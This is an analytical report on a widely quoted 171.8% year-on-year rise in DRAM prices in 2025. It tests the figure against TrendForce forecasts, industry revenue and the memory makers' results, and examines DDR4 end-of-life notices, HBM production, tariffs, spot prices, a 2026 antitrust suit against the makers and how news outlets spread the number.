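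The fall in November 2024 distorts later year-on-year comparisons. In October 2025 the chip cost $7.00, 312% more than the $1.70 it cost a year before. If the price had stayed at $7.00 in November, the yearly rise would have jumped to 419%, because the price a year earlier had fallen to $1.35.

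## What wider price and revenue data show for the same quarter

The 171.8% figure may come from the price of one DDR4 chip. TrendForce's quarterly price ranges, the industry's revenue and the makers' own results all show that DRAM prices as a whole rose far less. The average price of DRAM, including HBM, was probably less than 50% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

### Compounding TrendForce's quarterly ranges

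Multiplying TrendForce's four quarterly changes from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 gives the yearly change. Each quarterly change is a range, so there are two products, one from the lowest numbers and one from the highest.

TrendForce published its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2024 on 9 October 2024 as *Average Price of Overall DRAM Projected to Rise 8–13% in 4Q24* (2024). TheLostSwede reproduced the ranges for each type of memory on the hardware site TechPowerUp, in *Slowing Demand Growth Constrains Q4 Memory Price Increases*. The ranges for the next two quarters come from TrendForce's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* (2024) and *Downstream Inventory Reduction Eases DRAM Price Decline in 2Q25* (2025). Most of the ranges for the third quarter of 2025 come from TrendForce's July forecast. The exceptions are consumer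 DDR4 and the two kinds of phone memory (LPDDR4X and the newer LPDDR5X), whose ranges TrendForce raised in August in *DDR4 and LPDDR4 Supply Tightens Sharply in 2H25* (2025).

| Type of memory | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 0 to +5% | −13 to −8% | −5 to 0% | +10 to +15% | −9 to +11% |
| All DRAM, with HBM | +8 to +13% | −5 to 0% | +3 to +8% | +15 to +20% | +22 to +46% |
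| PC | 0% | −13 to −8% | 0% | +8 to +13% | −6 to +4% |
| Server | 0 to +5% | −10 to −5% | 0% | +3 to +8% | −7 to +8% |
| LPDDR5X | 0% | −8 to −3% | 0 to +5% | +10 to +15% | +1 to +17% |
| LPDDR4X | −10 to −5% | −13 to −8% | −5 to 0% | +38 to +43% | +3 to +25% |
| Consumer DDR4 | 0% | −15 to −10% | 0 to +5% | +85 to +90% | +57 to +80% |

The working for conventional DRAM is:

Low: 1.00 × 0.87 × 0.95 × 1.10 = 0.909, a fall of 9.1%

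High: 1.05 × 0.92 × 1.00 × 1.15 = 1.111, a rise of 11.1%

With HBM included, it is:

Low: 1.08 × 0.95 × 1.03 × 1.15 = 1.215, a rise of 21.5%

High: 1.13 × 1.00 × 1.08 × 1.20 = 1.464, a rise of 46.4%

Even consumer DDR4, which goes into televisions, networking equipment and industrial controllers, would have risen only 19–37% over the year, less than half of 171.8%, based on TrendForce's July forecast of a 40–45% rise for the third quarter. TrendForce called the third-quarter increase in LPDDR4X prices the largest in nearly a decade, but much of it made up for earlier falls.

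These are forecasts, and at least two of them were wrong. TrendForce expected the average price of all DRAM to rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2024, but TrendForce's *Server DRAM and HBM Contributed to 9% QoQ Increase* (2025) reports that it fell. TrendForce's *Weak Demand Outlook and Rising Inventory and Supply Pressure DRAM Prices Down* (2024) reports that contract prices for DDR4 and LPDDR4X were already falling by mid-November 2024. Even if the average for all DRAM had stayed level that quarter, the yearly range would drop from 22–46% to 13–30%.

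The forecast for the second quarter of 2025 was wrong in the other direction. New American tariffs took effect on 9 April, followed by a 90-day grace period for most regions, and buyers rushed to stock up before it ended. TrendForce's *U.S. Tariffs Spurs Surge in Stockpiling* (2025) forecast larger price increases but gave no new range. TrendForce later forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise that quarter, not fall, according to I-Connect007's *DRAM Revenue Drops 5.5% in the First Quarter of 2025*. The only revised number comes from a Korean blog post, *메모리 관련 데이터*, which reproduces a TrendForce text that raised the forecast for server DDR4 from 5–10% to 18–23%.

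A blog is a weak source, but its figure can be used to test the 171.8% claim. If all conventional DRAM, not only server DDR4, had risen by 23% in the second quarter, the yearly rise would have been 37%, even with the highest number in every other range. To reach 171.8%, conventional DRAM would have had to rise by 145% in that one quarter, which is too large a difference for any plausible revision.

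The ranges are less useful for checking the price of DDR4. TrendForce published its forecast of an 85–90% rise for consumer DDR4 on 11 August, when only July's prices were known. The DDR4 8Gb chip, which belongs to the PC survey, cost $3.90 in July, 84% more than its second-quarter average and close to the forecast. But the chip rose to $6.30 by September. If consumer DDR4 rose in a similar way, the August forecast was much too low.

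TrendForce's 8–13% range for PC memory is harder to reconcile with the chip's price. The DDR4 8Gb's reconstructed average price rose 150% from the second quarter to the third. If DDR5 prices had stayed level, that rise would fit TrendForce's range only if DDR4 made up less than 9% of PC makers' memory spending. DDR4 may have been scarce enough for that, since TrendForce found that an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module for PCs cost more than its DDR5 equivalent in July.

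Alternatively, TrendForce's 8–13% range, which it left unchanged from July to late August, may have been too low. Suppose DDR4 made up 30% of the spending instead, and DDR5 prices rose by 10%. PC memory prices would then have risen 52% in the quarter. After the fall in early 2025, that would leave them about 40% up on the year, well above what TrendForce's ranges suggest but far below 171.8%.

### Revenue and shipments

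Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on price forecasts or the contract price survey. TrendForce's *Server DRAM and HBM Contributed to 9.9% QoQ Increase* (2025) reports DRAM industry revenue of $28.60 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024, up 9.9% from the previous quarter. Dividing by 1.099 gives $26.02 billion for the third quarter of 2024. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $41.4 billion, 59% higher than a year earlier.

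| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | $26.02 billion (derived) | |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $28.60 billion | +9.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | $27.0 billion (derived) | −5.5% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $31.63 billion | +17.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $41.40 billion | +30.9% |

Revenue equals the average price per bit multiplied by the number of bits shipped. (Makers count shipments in bits because a count of chips would treat a small chip and a large one as the same.) If the average price had been 2.718 times as high as a year earlier, shipments would have been:

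1.591 ÷ 2.718 = 0.585 of their earlier level

If makers had shipped as much memory as the year before at prices 171.8% higher, their revenue would have been $70.7 billion. It was $41.4 billion, so shipments would have had to fall by about 41% for prices to have risen that much.

Shipments almost certainly rose over the year, and the quarterly reports provide a rough minimum for the increase. In the fourth quarter of 2024, revenue rose 9.9% while the average price fell, so shipments must have grown by more than 9.9%. In the first quarter of 2025, revenue fell 5.5%, which I-Connect007 attributes to lower contract prices for conventional DRAM and a drop in HBM shipments. Both reduce the average price, so total shipments fell by less than 5.5%.

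Shipments then grew strongly in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* (2025). In the third, all three big makers reported more growth, and the smallest increase, at SK hynix, was in the high single digits. A cautious calculation takes 7% for the third quarter and no growth at all for the second:

1.099 × 0.945 × 1.00 × 1.07 = 1.11

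By this estimate, the industry shipped at least 11% more memory than a year earlier. Dividing the revenue ratio of 1.591 by 1.11 gives 1.43, so the average price rose by at most 43%. The actual increase was probably smaller, because the calculation treats the whole 17.1% rise in second-quarter revenue as a price increase.

Some of that 43% comes from makers selling more HBM, not from higher prices. For the quarter that ended in August 2025, analysts expected Micron's HBM revenue to rise more than sixfold from a year earlier, to $2.1 billion, and its revenue from other DRAM to rise 34%, to $6.8 billion (S&P Global, 2025). They put Micron's HBM price at almost four times that of its other DRAM.

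On those numbers, HBM went from about 6% of Micron's DRAM revenue to about 24%. With HBM at four times the price of other DRAM in both years, the change in mix alone would have raised Micron's average price by roughly 15%. The effect across the industry is uncertain because the makers started with different amounts of HBM. But the shift toward HBM means that the price of conventional DRAM, which is what most buyers mean by "DRAM", probably rose by less than the average.

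Revenue for particular kinds of memory also suggests moderate price increases. Mobile DRAM revenue rose by nearly 30% in the third quarter of 2025, mostly because of higher prices, according to TrendForce's *3Q25 Revenue Ranking among Mobile DRAM Suppliers*. Shipments were level or slightly up, so the average price can't have risen by much more than 30%. Server DRAM revenue rose 21%, according to TrendForce's *3Q25 Revenue Ranking among Server DRAM Suppliers*. Shipments also grew, so the average price rose by less than 21%. Consumer DRAM had the largest contract price increases, according to TrendForce's *3Q25 Revenue Ranking among DRAM Suppliers* (2025).

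Even with a 30% rise in the third quarter of 2025, mobile memory prices would have had to double between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025 to be up 171.8% on the year. TrendForce was forecasting price falls for most of that time.

Industry revenue is too broad a measure to check the price of a single chip. If a chip made up 2% of DRAM revenue in 2024 and its price then rose 171.8% with no change in shipments, it would add only 3.4% to the total. The price of the DDR4 8Gb could therefore have nearly tripled with little effect on industry revenue.

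### What the makers reported

DRAM makers report changes in their average selling prices only in approximate terms, such as "mid-teens", and usually for one quarter at a time. On its results call, Samsung Electronics (2025) reported that its average DRAM price rose by a mid-teens percentage in the third quarter of 2025. SK hynix's rose by a mid-single-digit percentage, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Micron's rose by a low-double-digit percentage in its June-to-August quarter, according to *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, a summary on a Motley Fool discussion board.

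Nanya, a much smaller Taiwanese maker that depends more on older chips, had a far larger increase. Han reports in *Nanya sees DDR4 price and volume growth; annual contract talks emerge* that the company's general manager, Pei-Ing Lee, put the rise at about 40%.

| Maker | Average selling price | Bits shipped | DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Up mid-teens % | Up mid-teens % | +30.4% |
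| SK hynix | Up mid-single digits % | Up high single digits % | +12.4% |
| Micron (June to August) | Up low double digits % | Up low teens % | +27% |
| Nanya | Up about 40% | Up about 31% (derived) | +84% |

Evertiq reports TrendForce's estimates of the revenue changes for Samsung, SK hynix and Nanya, and the Korean makers' own accounts are consistent with them. At Samsung, a 15% rise in price and a 15% rise in shipments would increase revenue by about 32%, close to the estimated 30.4%. At SK hynix, a 5% rise in price and an 8% rise in shipments would increase it by about 13%, compared with the estimated 12.4%.

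The figures for Micron match less well. TrendForce reports that Micron's DRAM revenue rose 53.2% to $10.65 billion, about twice the increase in the discussion board's summary. Micron's quarter ended a month before the calendar quarter, which may explain part of the gap. If Micron's revenue rose by only 27% from TrendForce's second-quarter figure, the industry total would be about $39.6 billion and the yearly rise would be 52% instead of 59%. That would make an average price rise of 171.8% even less likely.

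The two Korean makers' average prices also include different proportions of HBM. Samsung's HBM shipments grew by around 85% in the quarter, and Jaejune Kim, speaking for its memory business, said the larger share of HBM was one reason its average rose. Samsung's like-for-like prices may therefore have risen by less than the mid-teens. SK hynix reported strong price growth for conventional DRAM but an overall rise of only mid-single digits. HBM made up a larger share of its memory sales than of Samsung's, and HBM prices were changing less, so its average probably understates the increase for buyers of ordinary DRAM.

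DDR4 can also distort an average. TrendForce found that in the second quarter of 2025 SK hynix and Micron sold a larger share of DDR4, which was still cheap, and this held down their average prices.

Samsung's 15% average price rise in the third quarter of 2025 doesn't establish its yearly change, but a 171.8% yearly rise would mean its average price had already risen 136% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. TrendForce reports that Samsung's average price rose only slightly in the second quarter, and contract prices had fallen over the winter. SK hynix's total revenue, including NAND, was up 39% on the year. If its average price had risen 171.8%, its shipments would have halved.

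The price rise extended beyond DDR4. In its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron credited its record year partly to "broad-based DRAM pricing strength". Samsung also reported rising prices across the memory market, with sharp increases in the second half of 2025 for older products such as DDR4 and LPDDR4X.

A 171.8% rise would be most likely to show up in Nanya's sales. For Nanya's average price to have risen that much over the year, it would have had to be 94% higher in the second quarter of 2025 than in the third quarter of 2024, before the 40% jump. But TrendForce reports that Nanya's average price fell in the second quarter, and DDR4 prices were falling in late 2024. Nanya's average price therefore probably rose by less than 40% over the full year.

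The month-end contract price of the DDR4 8Gb chip almost doubled between March and June 2025, from $1.35 to $2.60. Surprisingly, Nanya's average price per bit was falling in the same period, even though the company relied on older memory. Nanya may have been delivering orders at prices agreed earlier, or selling more of its cheaper products.

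## What drove the rise: evidence from suppliers, buyers and the spot market

DDR4 became expensive in mid-2025 mainly because its makers announced that they would stop producing it and buyers rushed to order what was left. AI contributed to both, since the makers wanted to use their factories for more profitable memory, much of it for AI, and cloud providers were among the buyers. But the wider shortage, in which DDR5 prices also rose sharply, came mostly after the quarter that the 171.8% figure covers.

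### The DDR4 glut of 2024

The 171.8% rise is measured from the third quarter of 2024, when buyers wanted newer types of memory far more than older ones. Contract prices for all DRAM rose 8–13% that quarter as data centres bought DDR5 and HBM, according to the TrendForce release in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Micron*. Shipments of DDR4 and its phone equivalent, LPDDR4, fell as Chinese phone brands used up their stocks and Chinese DRAM makers added capacity.

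Two of those makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Fujian Jinhua, expanded DDR4 production and priced it aggressively. TechPowerUp reported that in late 2024 Chinese companies were offering DRAM at half the price of South Korean equivalents. As late as March 2025, TrendForce thought there was ample supply of LPDDR4X, a common version of LPDDR4, because a Chinese company was expanding rapidly. It expected the price to fall by up to 5% in the following quarter, according to TechPowerUp.

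CXMT then changed course. Han and Li, in *CXMT to scrap DDR4 in policy-fueled pivot*, reported for the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes that the company had begun mass production of DDR4 only in late 2024 but was already preparing to drop it for servers and PCs. Their industry sources put this down to the Chinese government, which wanted chipmakers to concentrate on AI and cloud computing. CXMT was big enough for the decision to matter. DigiTimes expected it to reach 280,000 to 300,000 wafers a month by late 2025, up to 15% of the world's DRAM output. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips.)

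By May 2025, DDR4 had become hard to find in China, and the price of 8Gb chips sold there under the Nanya brand had risen from just over $1 to $2.50. CXMT probably helped push DDR4 prices down in 2024, then helped push them up by leaving the market. But the evidence for its exit comes from unnamed sources, and CXMT had not issued a formal notice.

### The end-of-life notices

An end-of-life notice raises demand before it cuts supply. A company that builds DDR4 servers has to guess how much DDR4 it will need for the rest of the product's life and order it all before the deadline. If it guesses too low, it may have to buy the shortfall on the spot market at whatever the price is then, so it has good reason to guess high.

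Micron seems to have given notice first. On 30 January 2025, Kolbl, a marketing manager at Micron, told the company's embedded customers, who build memory into other equipment, that it had recently sent computer and data centre customers an end-of-life notice for two DDR4 designs (*PCN 35751 MICRON_End of Life of DRAM DDR4 Compute Segment*, Kolbl, 2025). Embedded customers could keep buying. The attached parts list includes 8Gb chips organised 1Gx8, the same type as the benchmark chip on which the 171.8% figure is probably based.

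That notice had no visible effect on the benchmark's contract price, which stayed at $1.35 through March. Buyers had stock, and they could still order from Samsung and SK hynix.

On 25 March, Micron wrote to its customers about price increases, and it confirmed this publicly the next day (Micron, 2025). The United States announced new tariffs in early April. On 22 April, Han and Wu reported that Samsung had told PC makers it would discontinue DDR4 modules by the end of the year and wanted final orders by early June (*Samsung to end DDR4 module production by 2025*). The benchmark price rose 22% in April, but these events were too close together for a monthly price to show the effect of each.

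By 21 May all three big makers had announced plans to discontinue DDR4 modules, and buyers were negotiating final orders and stockpiling, according to TrendForce's *EOL Plans for DDR4 Products Have Led to Price Hikes* (2025). TrendForce estimated that DDR4 contract prices had already risen more than 20% in the second quarter and might rise another 10% in the third. The price of the benchmark chip rose 50% in July.

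TrendForce's *Micron Confirms DDR4 Phase-Out with EOL Notices* (2025) reports that Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, confirmed in June that the company had sent end-of-life notices for DDR4 and LPDDR4 to PC and data centre customers. The press reports it cites differ on when Micron would stop, with one saying shipments would end within two to three months and another that production would wind down after the first quarter of 2026. The later date is more plausible because it roughly matches the Commercial Times schedule in TrendForce's *DDR4 Exit Timeline Unfolds for Top Memory Makers* (2025), which supplies most of the dates below.

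| Maker | Notice | Last orders | Last shipments, as planned in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | April 2025 | June 2025 | Mid-December 2025 |
| Micron | By January 2025 for two designs, confirmed more widely in June | Not reported | First quarter of 2026 |
| SK hynix | By May 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |

TrendForce reported in July that a second-quarter surge in DDR4 orders had led some makers to postpone their server DDR4 exits, which disrupted their transition to DDR5 and left a temporary gap in supply. Samsung revised its plan and could keep selling DDR4 into 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 production expected to continue until 2026*. It later delayed the shutdown again and signed a long-term contract that the customer couldn't cancel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to delay its planned DDR4 end-of-life*. Samsung reserved that memory for servers, so the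 delay did little for people building PCs.

Phone memory followed the same course. From April 2025, Korean and American makers announced that they would reduce or stop LPDDR4X production in 2026, but the phone processors that used it hadn't yet moved to newer memory. TrendForce considered LPDDR4X plentiful in March, but buyers panicked, and by August it was forecasting a 38–43% price rise for the third quarter. The factories were still running. Micron's notice for one group of 8Gb LPDDR4 chips sets the last order date at 30 March 2026 and the last shipment six months later, and TechNave, in *Samsung to end LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X production as transition to LPDDR5 begins*, expected Samsung's production to continue through 2026. Much of the price rise in 2025 therefore came from the expectation of a shortage.

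DDR4 was due for retirement even without the AI boom. The big makers stopped supplying DDR3 modules in 2018, eleven years after DDR3 came out, and by 2025 DDR4 was twelve years old. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung discontinuing DDR4 production in late 2025* suggested at the time that cheap Chinese memory gave the makers another reason to drop DDR4. AI also gave them a much more profitable use for their factories.

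### How HBM and server memory displaced DDR4

According to TrendForce's *Rising Demand and EOL Plans from Suppliers Drive Strong DDR4 Contract Price* (2025), memory makers planned to drop DDR4 because HBM, DDR5 and the newer phone memory had much higher profit margins. They were also moving DDR5 capacity to server memory, which left PC makers short of both DDR4 and DDR5.

HBM uses more factory capacity than its share of output suggests. In 2024 Micron told investors that HBM3E needed about three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. Many vertical connections run through each HBM chip to the layers above and below, taking up area that an ordinary chip could use for storage. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 99% chance of working, only about 89% of the stacks will work.

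If a maker moves 10 of every 100 wafers from DDR5 to HBM, the supply of ordinary memory to buyers falls by 10%. Those wafers produce only a third as many bits when used for HBM, so the maker's total bit output falls by nearly 7%.

The switch from DDR4 is less direct, because a maker has to refit an old DDR4 line before it can produce current DDR5 or HBM, and the line produces less during the work. Han and Li reported that Samsung and SK hynix were still making a little DDR4 on an older manufacturing process that doesn't need the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for newer chips. Micron was upgrading its lines in this way and planned to move equipment from Taiwan to the United States. The Commercial Times's industry sources expected that to interrupt supply for a while.

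Early 2025 offers a rough test of whether HBM production raises the price of ordinary memory. Samsung was redesigning its HBM3e, HBM shipments fell and the pressure on production eased. Buyers further down the chain ran down their stocks, and prices kept falling, as they had since late 2024, according to the TrendForce release in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #DDR4*. Ordinary memory got cheaper while HBM used less factory capacity, but weak demand for PCs and phones could have lowered prices on its own.

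### Why buyers ordered early

In June 2025 TrendForce said the direct causes of the rise in DDR4 contract prices were production cuts by DRAM makers and early buying ahead of changes to US tariffs. PC brands told their assemblers to speed up and get as many machines as possible into American shops before 9 July, when the tariff grace period was due to end.

TrendForce raised its forecast for the second-quarter increase in PC DDR4 prices from 3–8% to 13–18%. The same release confirms the server DDR4 forecast that the Korean blog had reproduced. The average price of the benchmark 8Gb chip rose 57% that quarter, well above even the new PC range.

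Tariffs explain the spring price increases better than the summer ones. Buyers who stockpile before a tariff deadline move their purchases forward, so orders should have weakened once the deadline passed. Washington extended the grace period to 1 August, but DDR4 contract prices kept rising through August and September.

Cloud providers had a longer-lasting effect. As they installed AI servers, they also needed more storage servers, so they ordered more DDR4. They also stockpiled it because of the end-of-life notices. The storage servers are the most direct link between AI and the price of DDR4, though TrendForce did not say how much memory they used.

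TrendForce's *DDR4, LPDDR4 Supply Tightens Sharply in 2H25* (2025) says DDR4 is standard in new data centres for AI computing. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's account a month earlier, which said new data centres were increasing demand for DDR5 and attributed the DDR4 orders to early restocking. Restocking and storage servers seem a more likely explanation for the DDR4 demand.

The makers filled server orders first, then PC orders, then orders for consumer DDR4. PC brands couldn't get most of the DDR4 they wanted. Many cut back their DDR4 models and built more DDR5 machines. Makers of consumer products placed smaller orders and had little bargaining power. Taiwanese suppliers couldn't fill the gap because they lacked the capacity and some of the right products.

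By July, contract prices for consumer DDR4 had risen by 60–85%, some of the steepest increases any buyers faced. These buyers' low priority for supply explains the increases better than the end-of-life notices do, since the notices were mostly for server and PC customers and the makers were still producing DDR4 for consumer products.

### What DDR4 and DDR5 spot prices reveal about AI demand

Spot prices for DDR4 and DDR5 moved in opposite directions in August 2025. The average price of a 16Gb DDR4 chip rose nearly 7%, to $9.17, while that of its DDR5 equivalent fell 3%, to $5.99, according to DigiTimes data in TechSpot (2025). (The article gives the sizes in gigabytes, but the prices are for 16-gigabit chips.) The older, slower chip cost 53% more than its replacement. These prices suggest that AI companies were not buying up memory of every kind that summer. New servers use DDR5, so such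 buying should have raised its price at least as fast as DDR4's.

DDR3 prices rose even faster, by 20% in July and another 13% in August, although AI servers use almost no DDR3. Samsung had decided in 2024 to stop making it and Taiwanese makers could supply only a little, so buyers panicked and the price rose.

The spot market as a whole was quiet, however. The spot price of the DDR4 8Gb chip rose 0.06% in the week to 3 September, from $4.875 to $4.878, and TrendForce saw no sign of a rally in demand. Contract prices for the same chip were climbing steeply in those months. Spot prices had already jumped in the second quarter, so the third-quarter contract increases look partly like large buyers catching up with a shortage that spot traders had priced in.

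That changed in the autumn, with the rises of 307% for DDR5 and 158% for DDR4 that TrendForce recorded up to 19 November. The DDR5 chip holds 16Gb and the DDR4 chip 8Gb, so the price per gigabyte gives a fairer comparison:

| Chip | Price around the start of September 2025 | Price in mid-November 2025 | Per gigabyte, September | Per gigabyte, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 8Gb | $4.88 | $12.76 | $4.88 | $12.76 |
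| DDR5 16Gb | $5.99 (August average) | About $24.40 (derived) | $3.00 | About $12.20 |

In early September a gigabyte of DDR4 cost about 60% more than a gigabyte of DDR5. Eleven weeks later the price of DDR5 had nearly caught up, as we would expect from a general memory shortage rather than a shortage of ageing DDR4 alone.

Little of this had happened by the end of the third quarter. The DDR4 8Gb chip was at $5.87 on 22 September, so about seven-eighths of its dollar increase up to mid-November came after that date. Most of the autumn's rise in spot prices therefore came too late to explain the 171.8% figure.

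The order of events suggests that AI demand contributed to the third-quarter rise in DDR4 prices mainly indirectly, through makers' decisions about what to produce, and to the later rise in DDR5 prices much more directly. By late September, TrendForce was forecasting that makers' preference for server memory and HBM would leave less memory for PCs, phones and other consumer products. In October, cloud providers increased their orders.

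The distinction isn't clean. Cloud providers were also buying DDR4 in the summer, and DDR5 contract prices rose moderately in the third quarter even as the spot price slipped in August. Spot trading was also thin, so a few sellers clearing stock could have produced a 3% fall. But a 53% premium for the older chip is too large for thin trading alone to explain.

### OpenAI's agreements came after the quarter

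OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK hynix, which news stories about the shortage often mention, can't explain the 171.8% rise in third-quarter contract prices. The companies announced the agreements on 1 October 2025, the day after the quarter ended, and DRAM makers and PC companies had been settling the quarter's prices in July and August.

The letters of intent could have affected prices in October and November, but only by making other buyers afraid of running short. The announcement set a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. That is about 45% of the world's output if 300,000 wafers is about 15%, as the DigiTimes estimate for CXMT implies. The supply was to come over several years, and OpenAI didn't take that much DRAM off the market that autumn, but a PC maker that took the target seriously would have had good reason to order early.

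### The case that the makers held back supply

Some commentators doubted that AI demand fully explained the rise. One column, reposted by 1001rss, was titled *DRAM prices are spiking, but I don't trust the industry's reasons why* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 costs soar as manufacturers pull the plug* (2025) called the DDR4 shortage "engineered scarcity". Three companies controlled nearly all the supply, all three were cutting it, and DDR4 had become more expensive than the newer DDR5. In a competitive market, at least one of them should have been tempted to keep making DDR4 and sell more of it.

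DRAM makers probably shipped at least 11% more bits in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so they were not cutting total output. The complaint must therefore be about which kinds of memory they made.

Profit explains that choice well for early 2025 but less well by August. HBM sold for a little over four times the price of DDR5 per bit but used about three times the wafer capacity, so a wafer of HBM brought in roughly a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. By August, DDR4 was selling on the spot market for 53% more than DDR5. This suggests that the profit gap had narrowed a lot, and it fits with Samsung's decision to keep its DDR4 line open. It doesn't prove that DDR4 had become the better business, because an old DDR4 line gets fewer bits from each wafer and most buyers didn't pay spot prices.

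### The lawsuit over DRAM supply

In June 2026, seventeen consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. Their complaint accuses the companies of conspiring to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM, in part through a coordinated "pivot to HBM and exit from DDR3 and DDR4", as quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026).

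Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002 and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*. Micron admitted taking part but avoided prosecution because it was the first to cooperate. (TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) incorrectly reports that Micron also pleaded guilty.) A second case, over rising prices in 2016 and 2017, was dismissed in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

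American law forbids competitors to agree on cutting supply, but it lets each watch the others and make the same cut independently. Plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of an agreement must therefore point to behaviour that would make little sense without one. The makers called the new suit a "repackaged version" of the one that failed, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. Judge Noël Wise disagreed and let it go ahead on 14 November 2026, LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) reports. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they plausibly describe a conspiracy, so the ruling does not establish that one existed.

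Judge Wise sided with the makers on several points. She didn't find the move to HBM suspicious in itself, since the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that HBM was more profitable when the move began. She also set aside the claims about DDR3, because Micron had kept making it.

The complaint alleges that all three makers decided between April and June 2025 to exit DDR4, while it was still in wide use. The makers replied that they had left on different timelines and feared Chinese competition. Judge Wise noted that this fear "is not in the complaint", and found that the makers had otherwise given no reason for leaving so suddenly and at the same time.

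Evidence from outside the complaint helps the makers on both points. Kolbl's letter dates Micron's first DDR4 notice to computer and data centre customers to January 2025 or earlier, before the quarter in which the three makers supposedly decided together to leave DDR4. But that notice covered only two designs, and Micron may have made the wider decision later. Chinese makers were selling DRAM at half the Korean price in late 2024. But by the spring CXMT was reportedly leaving DDR4 too, which made Chinese competition a weaker reason to go through with the exit.

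Some of the behaviour that most impressed the judge came too late to have affected the 171.8% rise. Micron announced the closure of Crucial, its consumer memory brand, on 3 December 2025. In January 2026, the three makers allegedly began asking customers near-identical questions about how they would use their memory. Even if the plaintiffs prove that these moves were part of a conspiracy, the moves can't explain prices between July and September 2025.

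### The makers' other explanations

The complaint traces the alleged restraint back to production cuts that began in late 2022. Memory makers were then in their worst downturn for more than a decade, and SK hynix and Micron were making operating losses. A company that loses money on each chip has reason to make fewer of them even without an agreement with its rivals. Samsung waited about four and a half months longer than the other two to cut production. Tom's Hardware thought this delay counted against a theory of joint action, but Judge Wise didn't think it was long enough to defeat the theory.

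Tom's Hardware put the cost of an advanced DRAM plant at $15 billion to $20 billion, and Deloitte (2026) estimates that building one and scaling up production often takes three to five years. A maker that saw DDR4 prices jump in April 2025 could not have opened a new factory by September. But construction times don't explain why the makers were closing DDR4 lines they already had. The plaintiffs also allege that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants, and if that is true, construction times are less of an excuse.

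DRAM makers' inventories had almost run out by late November 2025. If the makers had been hoarding chips to raise prices, their inventories should have been growing. Low inventories don't, however, rule out an agreement to produce less.

Samsung's postponed exit from DDR4 is better evidence against a firm agreement among the suppliers. When the price rose, Samsung kept producing, as a company acting alone would. A conspiracy could survive some cheating by its members, but separate decisions by three companies are enough to explain what happened to DDR4 in 2025.

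No regulator appears to have opened a public investigation into the three makers' 2025 DRAM output. On 15 July 2026, South Korean prosecutors raided the local operations of Rambus, Montage and Renesas over alleged price-fixing, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*. This criminal case is easy to mistake for such an investigation, but the raids targeted suppliers of the small chips that connect processors to memory, not the DRAM makers.

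Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have until 7 December 2026 to answer the California complaint. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs' lawyers could see the makers' internal messages about HBM and the end of DDR4 for the first time.

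## How news reports used the figure, and the comparison with gold

None of the English-language stories that repeated the 171.8% figure named a chip or gave the two prices behind it, so readers couldn't tell that it probably described a rise from $1.95 to $5.30 for one kind of DDR4 chip. The stories gave other prices instead, mostly for DDR5 and mostly from after the quarter had ended. Most also reported that DRAM had risen faster than gold, which is true of the DDR4 chip but probably not of DRAM as a whole.

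### How the figure spread

The Commercial Times must have published the figure by 5 November 2025, when Slashdot summarized the Tom's Hardware story but left out its credit to the newspaper. TweakTown lists both the newspaper and Tom's Hardware as sources, and has the fullest English account of the original article. The FPS Review's *DRAM Prices Skyrocket to a Record 171% YoY Level as Shortages Continue* also credits the Commercial Times. It calls the rise a record but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

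TechSpot was the first of these outlets to credit TrendForce. Yet TrendForce's *DRAM Quotes Reportedly Shift to Monthly as Samsung Largely Halts Contracts* (2025), published on 3 November, has no yearly figure. It repeats the forecast of an 18–23% rise for the fourth quarter and reports that suppliers closed very few deals in October. TechSpot may have known or assumed that the Commercial Times used TrendForce's prices. Two months later, Ngo repeated the TrendForce credit on VnExpress without mentioning the Commercial Times.

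Other writers changed what the number measured. *DRAM Prices Have Risen by a Whopping 172% This Year Alone*, by Zuhair on the hardware site Wccftech, rounded it up and gave no source. A later Tom's Hardware story, copied on the site 3DTested, described it as a rise in the price of memory sticks for desktop computers.

| Outlet or author | Date | Source credited | Price named | Period | Main cause given |
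|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | By 5 November 2025 | Commercial Times | DRAM contract prices | Year on year, "as of Q3 2025" | AI demand |
| Slashdot | 5 November 2025 | None, but links to Tom's Hardware | DRAM contract prices | Year on year, as of the third quarter | AI demand |
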